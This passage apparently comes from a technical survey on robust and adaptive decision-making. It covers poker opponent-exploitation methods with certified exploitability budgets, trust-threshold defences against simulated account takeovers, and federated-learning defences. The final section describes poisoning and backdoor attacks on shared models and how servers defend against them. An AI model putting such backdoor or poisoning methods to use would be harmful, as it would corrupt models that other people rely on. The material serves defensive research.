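The last row shows the simplest compromise, in which the player tosses a biased coin before each hand. This policy is as exploitable as calling with every queen but wins a quarter less. With the coin, the player makes both changes in equal proportion, although the first earns two chips from the maniac for each chip of exposure and the second only half a chip.

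### Best responses to poker programs

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, showed how badly a best response can do against an opponent it wasn't computed for. They used two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. They typically watched a program play five million hands and counted how often it took each action in each situation. They then computed the best response to those frequencies in a simplified game that groups similar cards together. They played the responses in the full game and measured winnings in millibets, or thousandths of a small bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets a hand.

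The best response to A60, a weak program, won 2,170 millibets a hand against it. The same strategy lost to the other seven programs in the test by 305 to 701 millibets a hand. CFR5, a near-equilibrium program, won only 93 millibets a hand against A60 but lost to none of its seven opponents. A60 beat every best response except the one built for it.

Even a small error in the opponent model reduced winnings. Two of the programs differed only in how long the solver had run. The best response to the first won 106 millibets a hand against it, while the best response to the second won only 75 against the first.

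### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling's remedy is to find the profitable deviations automatically by solving a modified game. In this game, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand with probability p and can play anything otherwise, and the player does not know which applies. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is called the restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1.

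The free part of the opponent exploits any weakness, so a deviation from equilibrium is worthwhile only if p times its gain against the model exceeds (1 − p) times its exposure. Against the maniac, calling with every queen gains twice its exposure, so it is worthwhile once p exceeds 1/3. Giving up the bluffs gains only half its exposure, so it is worthwhile once p exceeds 2/3. When p is between those values, the restricted response is the second row of the table.

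Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model than the restricted response. Choosing at random between the equilibrium and the best response can therefore do no better at the same exploitability. As p rises, winnings against the model increase with exploitability along a concave curve, so the first increases in exploitability bring the largest gains. In matching pennies, the tradeoff between missed opportunity and risk has a fixed rate, but a poker strategy covers many decisions, each with its own rate.

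The curve of gain against exploitability can bend sharply. Li and Huang (2026) computed it for Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two betting rounds, in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*. Against an opponent that calls far too often, the response at p = 0.5 earned 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

In the 2007 tests, the researchers chose p so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets a hand. The response to A60 won 582 millibets a hand from A60, six times as much as CFR5 did, and lost at most 45 a hand to any other program. The researchers measured winnings in the full game but computed exploitability in the simplified one, so an opponent who distinguishes cards that the simplified game groups together could win more than 100.

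They also tested a simple kind of adaptation, in which a learning algorithm chose among four prepared responses based on its results during matches of 1,000 hands. With restricted responses, it won more than CFR5 did against two programs it had no prepared response for. With plain best responses, it did poorly against those two programs. Even against the four opponents its responses were prepared for, the best-response version beat CFR5's average only because it won a lot from one of them.

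### Trust that varies with the data

A single value of p treats every part of the model as equally reliable. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) shows how this fails when the model is built from limited data. The opponent was an aggressive program close to equilibrium, which no strategy in the simplified game could beat by more than 28 millibets a hand. With a million observed hands, raising p increased winnings against the model but eventually reduced winnings against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the responses more exploitable and less profitable.

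The source of the data also mattered. Data from the program playing against itself was useless for computing restricted responses, because the program avoided many situations, and the model defaulted to always calling in those.

A data-biased response sets p separately for each decision point. Where the player has never observed the opponent, p is zero and the solver assumes a worst-case opponent. Elsewhere p rises with the number of observations. When p rose linearly over the first ten observations, the responses gained slightly even from a record of 100 hands, and self-play records became usable.

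Another version sets p = n/(n + s), where s is a constant. Johanson and Bowling prove that this maximises the player's lowest expected winnings over a set of priors, a criterion that Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms. Suppose s = 1 and the opponent has raised in three of four observed cases. The model gives a 75% probability of raising and p is 0.8, so the solver allows any probability from 60% to 80%. After 30 raises in 40 cases, the range narrows to between 73% and 76%. As evidence accumulates at each decision point, the player moves from the worst-case criterion towards the average-case one there.

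### Checking each strategy before playing it

A player who meets a new opponent has no record at all. Li and Huang built an agent that starts from equilibrium, gathers evidence as it plays and never adopts a strategy whose exploitability exceeds a chosen budget. At six checkpoints in a match of 800 hands, the agent carries out four steps:

1. **Detect.** It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups by card strength and by whether the opponent faces a raise. For every action in each group it keeps a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid however often the agent consults it. It flags an action only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
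2. **Model.** It assumes that the opponent plays like the equilibrium, except that each flagged frequency moves to the nearest edge of its interval.
3. **Respond.** It computes a restricted response to this model, with p applied at each decision point as in the data-biased method.
4. **Check.** It computes the exploitability of the complete strategy by finding the best possible reply in the original game. It adopts the strategy only if the result is within the budget, and otherwise tries a lower p.

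The first two steps are deliberately cautious. Suppose the equilibrium calls 30% of the time in some group, and the opponent has called in 65% of 155 cases. The agent's formula gives an interval of about 47% to 83%, so the agent flags the action. The opponent has called 35 percentage points more often than the equilibrium, but the agent's model calls only 17 points more often.

Safety depends only on the fourth step. If no reply can win more than 0.15 chips a hand on average against a strategy, that limit holds however the strategy was chosen, even if the opponent knows it. A bad model can therefore lead to a missed opportunity, but it cannot push the expected loss above the budget. The guarantee covers only the average loss, so a player can still lose more during a run of bad cards.

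#### The test with 24 opponents

Li and Huang tested the agent in Leduc hold'em against 24 programmed opponents, in ten repetitions of 800 hands each, with a budget of 0.15. Half the opponents played the equilibrium apart from one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other half deviated slightly at many decision points. The table gives the average gain over equilibrium in the last fifth of the hands, and the largest exploitability of any strategy used.

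| Rule | Gain, chips a hand | Largest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | close to 0 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | not certified |
| Restricted response, fixed p = 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Certified agent | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The binary gate plays the equilibrium, tests a suspected weakness in one hand out of ten, and switches to a full best response once its winnings confirm the weakness. It lost money overall against three opponents because it kept losing it on tests that neither confirmed nor ruled out the weakness.

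The fixed mixture used the same model as the certified agent and won slightly more, but it exceeded the budget almost fourteenfold because a best response overreacts to small deviations. In Kuhn poker, if an opponent bluffs even slightly more often than at equilibrium, the best response is to call with every queen, which gains almost nothing and carries the full exposure of 0.111. A restricted response to the same opponent would stay at the equilibrium unless p were close to one.

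The check itself added little to the gain, since a fixed p of 0.5 earned almost as much as the certified agent. That fixed p also happened to stay within the budget. In a smaller test with six of the opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248, and the rule included no check that would have detected this. Doubling the certified agent's budget to 0.30 in this smaller test raised its gain from 0.160 to 0.234.

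#### Why most of the possible gain remained

The certified agent earned only 18% of what it would have earned with perfect knowledge. The budget accounts for part of the gap, and slow detection for much of the rest. In 800 hands, the agent saw between 40 and 155 decisions in each group. The intervals extend about 35 percentage points on either side with 40 decisions, and about 18 with 155. With the ten-point margin added, an observed frequency has to differ from equilibrium by roughly 45 points in the first case and 28 in the second before the agent reacts.

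Obvious blunders can pass that threshold, but small deviations rarely do. The restricted response with a fixed p of 0.5, which uses the same detector as the agent, gained 0.370 chips a hand from the opponents with blunders and 0.017 from the others. In longer matches, with a detector better suited to them, the certified agent responded to one of the 12 subtle opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Two of its responses in the longest matches lost about 0.002 chips a hand, well within the budget.

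An agent can also miss an opponent's large blunders if they are rare. In a ten-card version of Leduc hold'em, a best response would have won at least 1.30 chips a hand from each of three opponents. The agent won nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation in which they blundered came up too rarely.

#### Opponents that plan around the learner

The guarantee holds even if the opponent is dishonest or changes strategy, so Li and Huang tested it against deliberate deception. One opponent played with an obvious weakness until the agent adapted, then switched to the best reply. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a budget. Another opponent knew the agent's strategy and played the best reply in every hand. The agent's worst expected loss was 0.063 chips a hand, which exactly matched the check's prediction, while the system without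 a budget lost 1.79 on average.

The poker agent limits the damage from deception but leaves the incentive to deceive in place, whereas the menus of Gan and colleagues remove an attacker's reason to imitate another type. The agent can limit the damage because the exact check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, while computing a response takes almost seven seconds. Texas hold'em is far too large for the same check, and Li and Huang leave that game to future work.

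### Evidence hidden by folds

Playing more hands of poker does not always give better evidence about an opponent, because a fold ends the hand before the opponent reveals any cards. Suppose an opponent holds strong and weak cards equally often and folds to 40% of bets. It may be folding 20% of its strong hands and 60% of its weak ones, or the reverse. The public record is the same in both cases, but the right response differs.

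Guo (2026) proves in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that the usual estimate, which counts only hands where the cards are shown, generally converges to the wrong value. In this example, it would put the fold rate at zero for both kinds of hand. The interval around such an estimate shrinks as data accumulate and eventually excludes the true value.

The remedy is to play so that every call leads to a showdown. If the opponent holds strong cards half the time but shows them after only 40% of bets, the opponent must have folded them after the other 10%, or one strong hand in five. Playing this way can mean staying in with cards the player would otherwise fold. Guo therefore allows only probing strategies that meet a worst-case budget and calculates how often they can reach the situation of interest. A larger budget allows more frequent observation,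 with diminishing returns. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many hands.

Against an opponent that folded too often in the last betting round, this method raised the certified gain from 0.485 to 0.692 with a million hands. The budget holds against any opponent, but the estimates assume that the opponent does not change. Li and Huang's agent divides each unseen hand among the cards that the opponent could have held, so it may misjudge folding behaviour in the way Guo describes, though its exploitability check would still be correct.

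### Agents that learn to adapt

Three poker agents from 2026 are memory-based policies that train on many opponents to learn how to adapt. Leduc hold'em is a main test for all three.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains a transformer in two phases. The transformer first plays the equilibrium while learning to predict the opponent's actions. It then learns to imitate the best response to each training opponent, keeping some weight on the equilibrium when the opponent has few weaknesses. Against 12 new opponents, it gained an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand over the equilibrium. Most of this gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, and the average over the other 11 was about 0.04. It did worse than the equilibrium against four opponents, including a loss of 0.171 against one that called slightly too often.

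AlphaExploitem, an agent built by Murgoci and colleagues, reads the full record of earlier hands and learns by trial and error, playing against strong and weak earlier versions of itself and simple programs such as the maniac. In Leduc hold'em it won 1.10 big blinds a hand from the weak programs it had trained against and 1.16 from new ones, while an equilibrium strategy won 0.41 and 0.53. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the trained agent, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52, so its whole advantage over equilibrium against the new programs came from using the record.

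AlphaExploitem won about 60% of what best responses would have won from the new opponents, a much larger share than Li and Huang's certified agent did. But AlphaExploitem's opponents were far weaker. One of them raised three-quarters of the time regardless of its cards, a pattern that an agent can detect in only a few hands.

Neither study reports its agent's exploitability. Both test safety by having the agent play against an equilibrium strategy. StratFormer lost 0.05 big blinds a hand more against it than the equilibrium strategy itself did, and AlphaExploitem lost a little. This test can miss a serious weakness. In Kuhn poker, for example, the best response to the maniac has an exploitability of 0.167 but breaks even against an equilibrium opponent. That opponent bluffs just often enough that calling and folding with a queen do equally well, so a player who always calls with a queen loses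 nothing by it.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports exploitability. Its agent starts from a fixed near-equilibrium strategy and has a limited allowance for departing from it over a whole session. At each decision, the agent estimates the local risk of departing and whether the allowance would be worth more later. If the opponent's recent behaviour differs sharply from its earlier behaviour, the agent returns to the starting strategy.

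The agent had an exploitability of 0.0264, compared with 0.0163 for its starting strategy, 0.0516 for StratFormer in the same test and 0.1564 for a plain best response. It gained more from weak opponents than StratFormer (0.072 against 0.066) but less than the plain best response (0.110). These figures aren't comparable with Li and Huang's, whose best responses reach an exploitability of 3 or more in Leduc hold'em.

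| Agent | Opponent in the exposure test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Huang, certified agent | Best reply to every strategy before use | At most 0.150 |
| Hu and colleagues, SafeAdapt-Poker | Best reply within one hand, with the agent's memory frozen | 0.0264 |
| Caen and colleagues, StratFormer | Equilibrium player | 0.05 worse than equilibrium |
| Murgoci and colleagues, AlphaExploitem | Equilibrium player | Small loss |

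Freezing the memory matters because an opponent can use early hands to shape what the agent does in later ones. Hu and colleagues test this separately with an opponent that invites exploitation and then changes its play at a set hand. Their agent recovered after about 12 hands, compared with 27 for StratFormer. But the opponent did not look for the most damaging moment or change. Li and Huang's check covers an opponent that does, because each strategy passes the check before use and then stays fixed until the next checkpoint.

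The allowance in SafeAdapt-Poker gives only a loose guarantee. It limits the total Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the agent's action probabilities differ from those of the starting strategy. If the total is at most B, expected winnings against any opponent change by no more than √(2B) times the largest amount a player could win or lose in the session. An allowance of 0.04 would permit a change of up to 28% of that amount. The low measured exploitability is therefore much stronger evidence of safety than the allowance.

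Hu and colleagues also tested their agent in a simplified version of no-limit Texas hold'em, where they could not compute exploitability. Instead, they used an opponent that looks only a short way ahead when searching for good replies. This opponent won less from their agent than from the starting strategy, but a stronger search might have found weaknesses it missed.

### Known payoffs and opposed interests

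All these calculations require the complete rules of the game, because finding the best reply requires knowing every action open to the opponent and the payoff of every outcome. A network defender can list only the attacks they know about and can only estimate the damage from each. An exploitability figure computed from that list would leave out every other attack, just as a maximum over listed types leaves out unlisted ones.

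Poker is also zero-sum, so the opponent's most profitable reply is the one that hurts the player most. In a game that is not zero-sum, such as the account problem, intruders who pursue their own aims may do less damage than the worst case allows. A budget that assumes the worst case could then rule out useful adaptation.

A cautious policy also gives up unusually little in poker. The equilibrium strategy never loses on average, and it still won about half a big blind a hand from AlphaExploitem's new opponents. In the visitor table, by contrast, the minimax mix raised the mean loss from 4 to 7, so a defender who starts from the safe policy accepts a higher average loss before deciding how far to depart from it.

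## The three policies compared directly in simulated account takeovers

Outside small games like Leduc hold'em, researchers usually have to use simulation to estimate how much a policy loses. Ge and colleagues did this for account takeovers in a six-page workshop paper at the INFOCOM networking conference in May 2023. They ran an average-case, a meta-learned and a robust policy against the same simulated intruders.

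### How alerts lead to a reset

To update the trust score, the administrator first allows for the chance that the account has changed hands, then applies Bayes's rule to the presence or absence of an alert.

In a fairly secure system, an intruder captures an unattended legitimate account with probability 0.05 per step and keeps a captured one with probability 0.8. If trust is 0.9 and the administrator does nothing, the chance that the account is legitimate one step later is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. An intruder is nine times as likely as a legitimate user to set off an alert, so an alert lowers trust to 0.44, while a step without one raises it to 0.98. With a threshold of 0.6, the alert triggers a reset, which raises the chance that the account is legitimate to 0.84.

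The same evidence leads to different scores in a vulnerable system. If the capture probability is 0.5, trust falls to 0.09 after an alert and to 0.89 even without one. The update uses the intruder's true probabilities, which a real administrator would have to guess. In this model, therefore, even a fixed-threshold policy uses a score fitted to the intruder it faces.

The threshold form comes from *Trust Threshold Policy for Explainable and Adaptive Zero-Trust Defense in Enterprise Networks* (Ge and Zhu, 2022), which showed that it is optimal under mild conditions. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) finds a threshold structure in a related model. Ge and Zhu's conditions limit which types the simulations can include. When Ge and colleagues vary the system's vulnerability, the capture probability can be at most 0.7. When they vary the intruder's stealthiness,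 the probability of keeping an unattended account must be at least 0.6.

### One step towards a better threshold

To adapt, the administrator simulates thresholds slightly above and below the current one and compares their costs. If the current threshold is 0.6, and thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 give costs of 28 and 30, the estimated slope is (28 − 30)/0.2 = −10. With the study's step size of 0.005, the threshold rises by 0.05 to 0.65.

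The adapted thresholds moved in the right direction, rising for more vulnerable systems and stealthier intruders. They worked best for types close to the average of the training mix, which suggests that one small step is not enough to adapt to an unusual intruder.

This step requires more information than a few alerts provide, because the cost of a run depends on who held the account, which the administrator cannot see. The administrator needs either a simulator that already behaves like the new intruder or an investigation that later establishes who held the account. With an accurate simulator, they could skip the single step and search the whole range from 0 to 1 for the best threshold.

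The obvious alternative to gradient-based adaptation is to keep a posterior over types. Li (2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's authors, describes gradient-based adaptation as more computationally efficient than this Bayesian approach. That advantage matters less here because each test has only one unknown number, and a posterior over twenty possible values would be easy to compute.

### Costs under two mixes of intruders

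For the main comparison, Ge and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups known to use them. They counted the techniques recorded for each group and used the histogram of those counts as the distribution of stealthiness. They also tested the policies on a worst-case mix, which is meant to favour the attacker types that cause the administrator the greatest losses.

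The table gives mean total costs, with standard deviations over 50 runs. Regret here is a policy's extra cost compared with the best of the three policies on the same mix.

| Policy | Empirical mix | Worst-case mix | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 28.89 ± 1.11 | 36.18 ± 0.86 | 3.70 |
| Meta-learned | 27.89 ± 0.66 | 33.75 ± 1.51 | 1.27 |
| Robust | 32.11 ± 0.95 | 32.48 ± 1.39 | 4.22 |

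The meta-learned policy costs less than the average one on both mixes, by 1.00 and 2.43, so on these figures the choice is between the meta-learned and robust policies. Minimax selects the robust policy because its cost on its more expensive mix, 32.48, is the lowest of the three policies. Minimax regret selects the meta-learned policy because the robust one saves only 1.27 on the worst-case mix and costs 4.22 more on the empirical mix.

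An administrator who can assign a probability w to the worst-case mix doesn't need either rule. The meta-learned and robust policies perform equally well in expectation when 4.22(1 − w) = 1.27w, or w ≈ 0.77, and the robust policy is better only above that. The robust policy beats the average policy once w exceeds about 0.47, so an administrator who left out the meta-learned policy would choose the robust one at a much lower probability of the worst-case mix.

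The break-even probability of 0.77 is approximate. If the 50 runs are independent, the saving of 1.27 has a standard error of about 0.29. Moving the saving two standard errors in either direction gives a break-even probability between 0.70 and 0.86. Even 0.70 is a lot of confidence to place in the worst-case mix.

An administrator could lower the largest regret further by choosing at random, using the meta-learned policy with probability 0.77 and the robust one otherwise. The expected regret would then be 0.98 on either mix.

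These regrets cover only two mixes of intruder types and three policies. Regret could be larger against a single type of intruder than against either mix, and adding a better policy to the comparison would raise every regret in the table.

The worst-case mix may not be the worst one possible, either. Training starts with 1,000 sampled types, each with a weight of 0.001, and draws ten at a time. Each drawn type's weight then rises by its cost times a step size that starts at about 0.0016. For a cost of 30, the increase is almost 0.05, or nearly fifty times the original weight. A type that costs 34 gains only about a third more than one that costs 25, so early on, whether a type is drawn matters much more than how costly it is. Later draws follow the new weights, which can reinforce the effect of the early random draws. All three policies cost more on the resulting mix than on the empirical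 one, but a different mix might be harder still.

### Ten smaller comparisons

Ge and colleagues also compared the meta-learned and average policies on ten artificial mixes. Five vary how easily an intruder captures an unattended account (vulnerability), and the other five vary how likely the intruder is to keep it undetected (stealthiness).

| What varies | Mean probability | Meta-learned | Average | Saving |
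|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.05 | 18.98 ± 1.01 | 19.07 ± 1.45 | 0.09 |
| Vulnerability | 0.15 | 22.69 ± 1.50 | 23.63 ± 1.68 | 0.94 |
| Vulnerability | 0.35 | 29.10 ± 1.54 | 29.45 ± 1.77 | 0.35 |
| Vulnerability | 0.55 | 30.63 ± 1.70 | 31.51 ± 1.90 | 0.88 |
| Vulnerability | 0.65 | 31.25 ± 1.23 | 32.01 ± 1.41 | 0.76 |
| Stealthiness | 0.65 | 25.46 ± 0.41 | 26.01 ± 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Stealthiness | 0.70 | 27.89 ± 0.54 | 28.40 ± 0.77 | 0.51 |
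| Stealthiness | 0.80 | 29.08 ± 0.53 | 31.10 ± 0.55 | 2.02 |
| Stealthiness | 0.90 | 32.98 ± 0.79 | 33.52 ± 1.03 | 0.54 |
| Stealthiness | 0.95 | 34.15 ± 0.74 | 34.23 ± 0.57 | 0.08 |

The meta-learned policy has a lower mean cost than the average policy in every row, but the savings are mostly small. The largest is 6.5% of the average policy's cost, and the rest are at most 4%. Three of the ten savings (0.08, 0.09 and 0.35) are about one standard error or less, so they could easily be noise. The other seven are more than two standard errors from zero.

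Ge and colleagues also write that the meta-learned policy has less variance than the average policy on all five stealthiness mixes, but by their own figures it has more on the last one, with a standard deviation of 0.74 against 0.57. The gap is wider on the worst-case mix in the main comparison, at 1.51 against 0.86.

Lower variance would in any case be a weaker benefit than it sounds, because the standard deviations measure how much the average cost changes between runs of the experiment, not how much the cost differs between intruders. A policy with a very stable average could still fail against the same rare type in every run.

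### What the average policy was

In their theory, Ge and colleagues define the average policy as the one with the lowest mean cost over the mix. For the tests, they describe it as the best policy for the mean scenario, a single intruder whose probability equals the average of the mix. These two policies differ unless the cost function has a special shape.

In the earlier gradient example, averaging the parameters of the flat and steep types gives a type whose best setting is 0.5, but the mean loss is lowest at 0.8. Using 0.5 instead of 0.8 for both types raises the mean loss before adaptation from 0.20 to 0.31.

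Some of the meta-learned policy's advantage may therefore come from a better starting threshold rather than from adaptation. One adaptation step usually moves the threshold only a little, so the best starting threshold for one step should be close to the best threshold without adaptation. The threshold that is best without adaptation is the true average-case policy, which the study did not test.

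Two more tests would separate the explanations, one of the true average-case threshold without adaptation and one of the meta-learned threshold without its gradient step. Until then, the figures support the whole meta-learning procedure over a policy tuned to the mean intruder, but they don't show how much of the saving comes from adapting.

### Resetting at every step

Because the study has no fixed robust policy, it cannot show what an administrator would lose by guarding against the worst type without adapting.

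The published parameters make it possible to calculate the cost of one simple fixed policy, which is to reset the account at every step. This is the threshold policy with a threshold of 1. Vulnerability and stealthiness describe what happens when the administrator does nothing, so neither affects its cost. Let A be the total expected cost if an intruder holds the account at the start and L the cost if a legitimate user does. Each step counts 86% as much as the one before, an intruder survives a reset 20% of the time, and an intruder captures a legitimate account during a reset 10% of the time. The costs then satisfy

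A = 10 + 0.86(0.2A + 0.8L) and L = 3 + 0.86(0.1A + 0.9L),

which gives A ≈ 33.8 and L ≈ 26.1.

Even from the worse start, constant resetting has a lower cost than the average policy's 36.18 on the worst-case mix. It also beats the robust policy's 32.48 on that mix if the account is more than about 17% likely to start out legitimate. Above about 77%, it has a lower cost than all three policies on both mixes. Ge and colleagues do not list the initial trust they used, so which case applies can't be determined from the parameters alone.

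In the stealthiness tests, no policy could achieve a much lower cost than constant resetting. An unattended account has a 50% chance of being captured at each step, compared with 10% during a reset. Leaving a legitimate account alone lowers the immediate cost by 3 but raises expected later costs by about 2.6. Even an administrator who could always see who held the account would incur a cost of about 32.4 when starting with a compromised account and 24.4 when starting with a legitimate one, at most 1.7 less than by resetting every time.

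This makes some of the reported costs hard to explain. The meta-learned policy's mean cost ranges from 25.46 to 34.15 across the five stealthiness mixes, but for any fixed initial trust, the best achievable cost can vary by no more than 1.7 across them. If every test used the same initial trust, a cost of 25.46 would be possible only if the account were at least 87% likely to start out legitimate. Constant resetting would then have a cost of no more than about 27.1, which is less than every entry in the main comparison. If that is not the case, the initial trust must have differed between tests, or the simulations must have used a setting that the paper does not list.

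Constant resetting is not a good policy in general. On the most secure mix, where the average capture probability is 0.05, the meta-learned policy has a cost of 18.98, well below the 26.1 for constant resetting. Still, the calculation shows that a comparison of sophisticated policies needs to include a simple fixed one, especially when the simulated threat is so severe that almost constant intervention is best.

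### Technique counts as a measure of stealth

The only real data in the main comparison are the counts of techniques recorded for each group; the intrusions, alerts and costs are simulated. A group with many known techniques may be more capable, or investigators may have studied it more. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the catalogue draws mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports. A very stealthy group could therefore have a short entry, which the study would treat as a sign of low stealthiness.

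*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) found that only 34% of the groups in ATT&CK have a technique that no other group uses, and noted that researchers had hardly examined how complete the profiles are. Each group also counts only once in the histogram, no matter how many accounts it attacks.

The list also keeps changing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 182 groups in the October 2026 version and adds techniques that use or target AI. A policy trained on the 2023 histogram would need at least a new estimate of the mix. The test on the worst-case mix addresses this kind of shift only within the study's range of stealthiness, with the other three probabilities held constant.

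### Later versions of the problem

Researchers have since done more to change the model than to check the original result. The comparison would be fairly easy to rerun because the model has only two account states and two actions.

Some of the changes remove the assumption that a type is a set of constants. Li, Pan and Zhu (2023), in *Decision-Dominant Strategic Defense Against Lateral Movement for 5G Zero-Trust Multi-Domain Networks*, model an intruder who chooses which device to enter next while the defender chooses which connections require extra authentication. The defender updates trust using a prediction of the intruder's strategy. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *Zero-Trust Cyber Resilience*, describe a similar defence that, in simulations, corrected a wrong initial trust score and quickly detected an account takeover. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*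 (2024), the attacker and defender both update possibly wrong models of the game.

*Model-Free Zero Trust Defense Method Based on Recurrent Actor-Critic Framework* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Bayesian trust score with a recurrent neural network that assesses trust from past observations. This removes the need to know the intruder's probabilities or compute the score for an unknown type, but the administrator no longer has a single threshold that a person can read and question. The paper reports excellent results in a simulation that combines security datasets with real-world data.

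In *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Godin and colleagues (2026) give their agent alternatives to isolating a machine completely. It can also ask a user to log in again, revoke access from a machine or restrict its connections. In a simulated network of 15 machines, the agent with these options achieved better security than an otherwise similar agent without them, and its defensive actions cost 28% as much. The researchers set the cost of each action themselves after consulting security staff, so the size of the saving depends partly on those choices.

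The agent trained against an intruder who picked machines at random, and was then tested without retraining against two intruders who searched systematically. Its security results worsened somewhat, but less than those of the three alternatives, and it shifted towards restricting connections. All the learning agents trained against the same type of intruder, so the experiment doesn't compare average-case with worst-case training. It does suggest that a cautious policy can cause less disruption when less disruptive responses are available.

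## Unfamiliar attackers in simulated federated learning and network defence

The intruders in the account-takeover tests differed only in a few probabilities, and the policies had trained on much the same range. Other researchers have used simulations of federated learning and computer networks to test defenders against attackers they had not trained against.

### Poisoned updates

In federated learning, a server keeps a shared model and sends it to a random selection of devices in each round. Each device trains the model a little on its private data and returns only the change, called an update. The server combines the updates and starts the next round. Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check directly whether a device computed its update honestly.

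An attacker who controls some of the devices can therefore send harmful updates. Untargeted poisoning makes the model less accurate in general. A backdoor leaves the model accurate on ordinary inputs but makes it give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

The server can limit the size of updates, discard extreme values or clean up the finished model, but the right setting for each defence depends on the attack. Li and colleagues tried several size limits on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, against an attack in which several devices each planted part of a backdoor. With a loose limit, the model classified 63% of ordinary images correctly, but the backdoor worked almost every time. Tightening the limit reduced the backdoor's success rate only to 44% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 36%. Their own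 defence resets the size limit, the share of extreme values to discard and the strength of the clean-up in every round.

### Responding to the adapted defence

A server can train a defence in simulation if the attack is known in advance. When only a list of possible attacks is known, the server's problem is a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game, in which the attacker's type comes from a known distribution, the defender commits first, and each round's moves change the state (here, the shared model) for the next round. *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense with Dynamic Threat Modeling* (Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar, 2024) credits this model to Sengupta and Kambhampati.

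Let U_θ(π, a) be the defender's expected loss when its policy is π and an attacker of type θ uses attack a. There are two ways to solve the game:

- the Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium minimises E[U_θ(π, a_θ)] over π, where a_θ is type θ's best attack against π;
- the meta-Stackelberg equilibrium minimises E[U_θ(φ(π, θ), a_θ)] over π, where a_θ is type θ's best attack against the adapted policy φ(π, θ).

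The adaptation rule φ is again one or more gradient steps, which the defender estimates from play against the actual attacker. Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, give a more general definition in which the defender also chooses φ, but they too use gradient steps in practice.

A small example shows why it matters which policy the attacker responds to. A defender guards one of two sites. An attacker gains 3 at site A or 2 at site B if the site is unguarded and nothing otherwise, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the defender guards each site half the time, the attacker does best at A, with an average gain of 1.5. If the defender then adapts by guarding A 80% of the time, the average loss falls to 0.6 as long as the attacker keeps going to A. But an attacker who responds to the new policy will switch to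 B and gain 1.6 on average, more than the original 1.5. The best adapted policy guards A 60% of the time, which limits the average loss to 1.2 at either site.

Training against scripted attackers gives the defender no reason to avoid overshooting like this. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines meta-learning with a Stackelberg game because an attacker may learn to evade the adapted defence.

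The meta-Stackelberg equilibrium still averages over types, so it belongs in the adaptive, average-case cell. It guards against the most damaging attack only within each type, and only if whatever helps the attacker hurts the defender. Li and colleagues assume this condition in their proofs. It fits untargeted poisoning, but an attacker who plants a backdoor shares the defender's goal of keeping the model accurate on ordinary inputs.

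To approximate the equilibrium, they add one step to the usual meta-learning loop. After the defence adapts to a sampled attack type, the attacker trains against the adapted defence. The attacker therefore learns to beat that defence but, unlike the imitating poacher in Gan and colleagues' example, has no incentive to mislead the adaptation itself.

A version of this algorithm that uses second derivatives provably gets close to a point where neither side can gain much from a small change of policy. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many iterations, each with about 16 times as many samples. The experiments use Reptile updates, which require less computation, but the proof does not cover them.

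### Attacks on the training list

The experiments simulate 100 devices, ten of which take part in each round. Five devices plant a backdoor, or 20 if they plant it in pieces. The number of devices that carry out untargeted poisoning is ten in the main text but 20 in an appendix.

The defence first trains in a smaller simulation with ten devices. The server has only 200 real images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and uses generative models to produce the rest. Once real training begins, the defence adapts for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 or 50 on MNIST.

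The table compares a meta-learned defence with three fixed ones on CIFAR-10. FLTrust weights updates using a small trusted dataset, and neuron clipping limits how strongly neurons in the trained model can activate. IPM and LMP are untargeted attacks, BFL is a backdoor attack, and DBA is a backdoor attack split across several devices. Each cell gives the model's accuracy on ordinary images, followed by the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent.

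| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FLTrust and neuron clipping | Meta-learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 / 10 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 10 |
| IPM | 14 / 3 | 68 / 11 | 67 / 10 | 69 / 6 |
| BFL | 71 / 100 | 71 / 100 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 1 |
| DBA | 70 / 78 | 70 / 80 | 66 / 99 | 67 / 28 |
| IPM and BFL | 31 / 82 | 69 / 100 | 68 / 3 | 69 / 0 |
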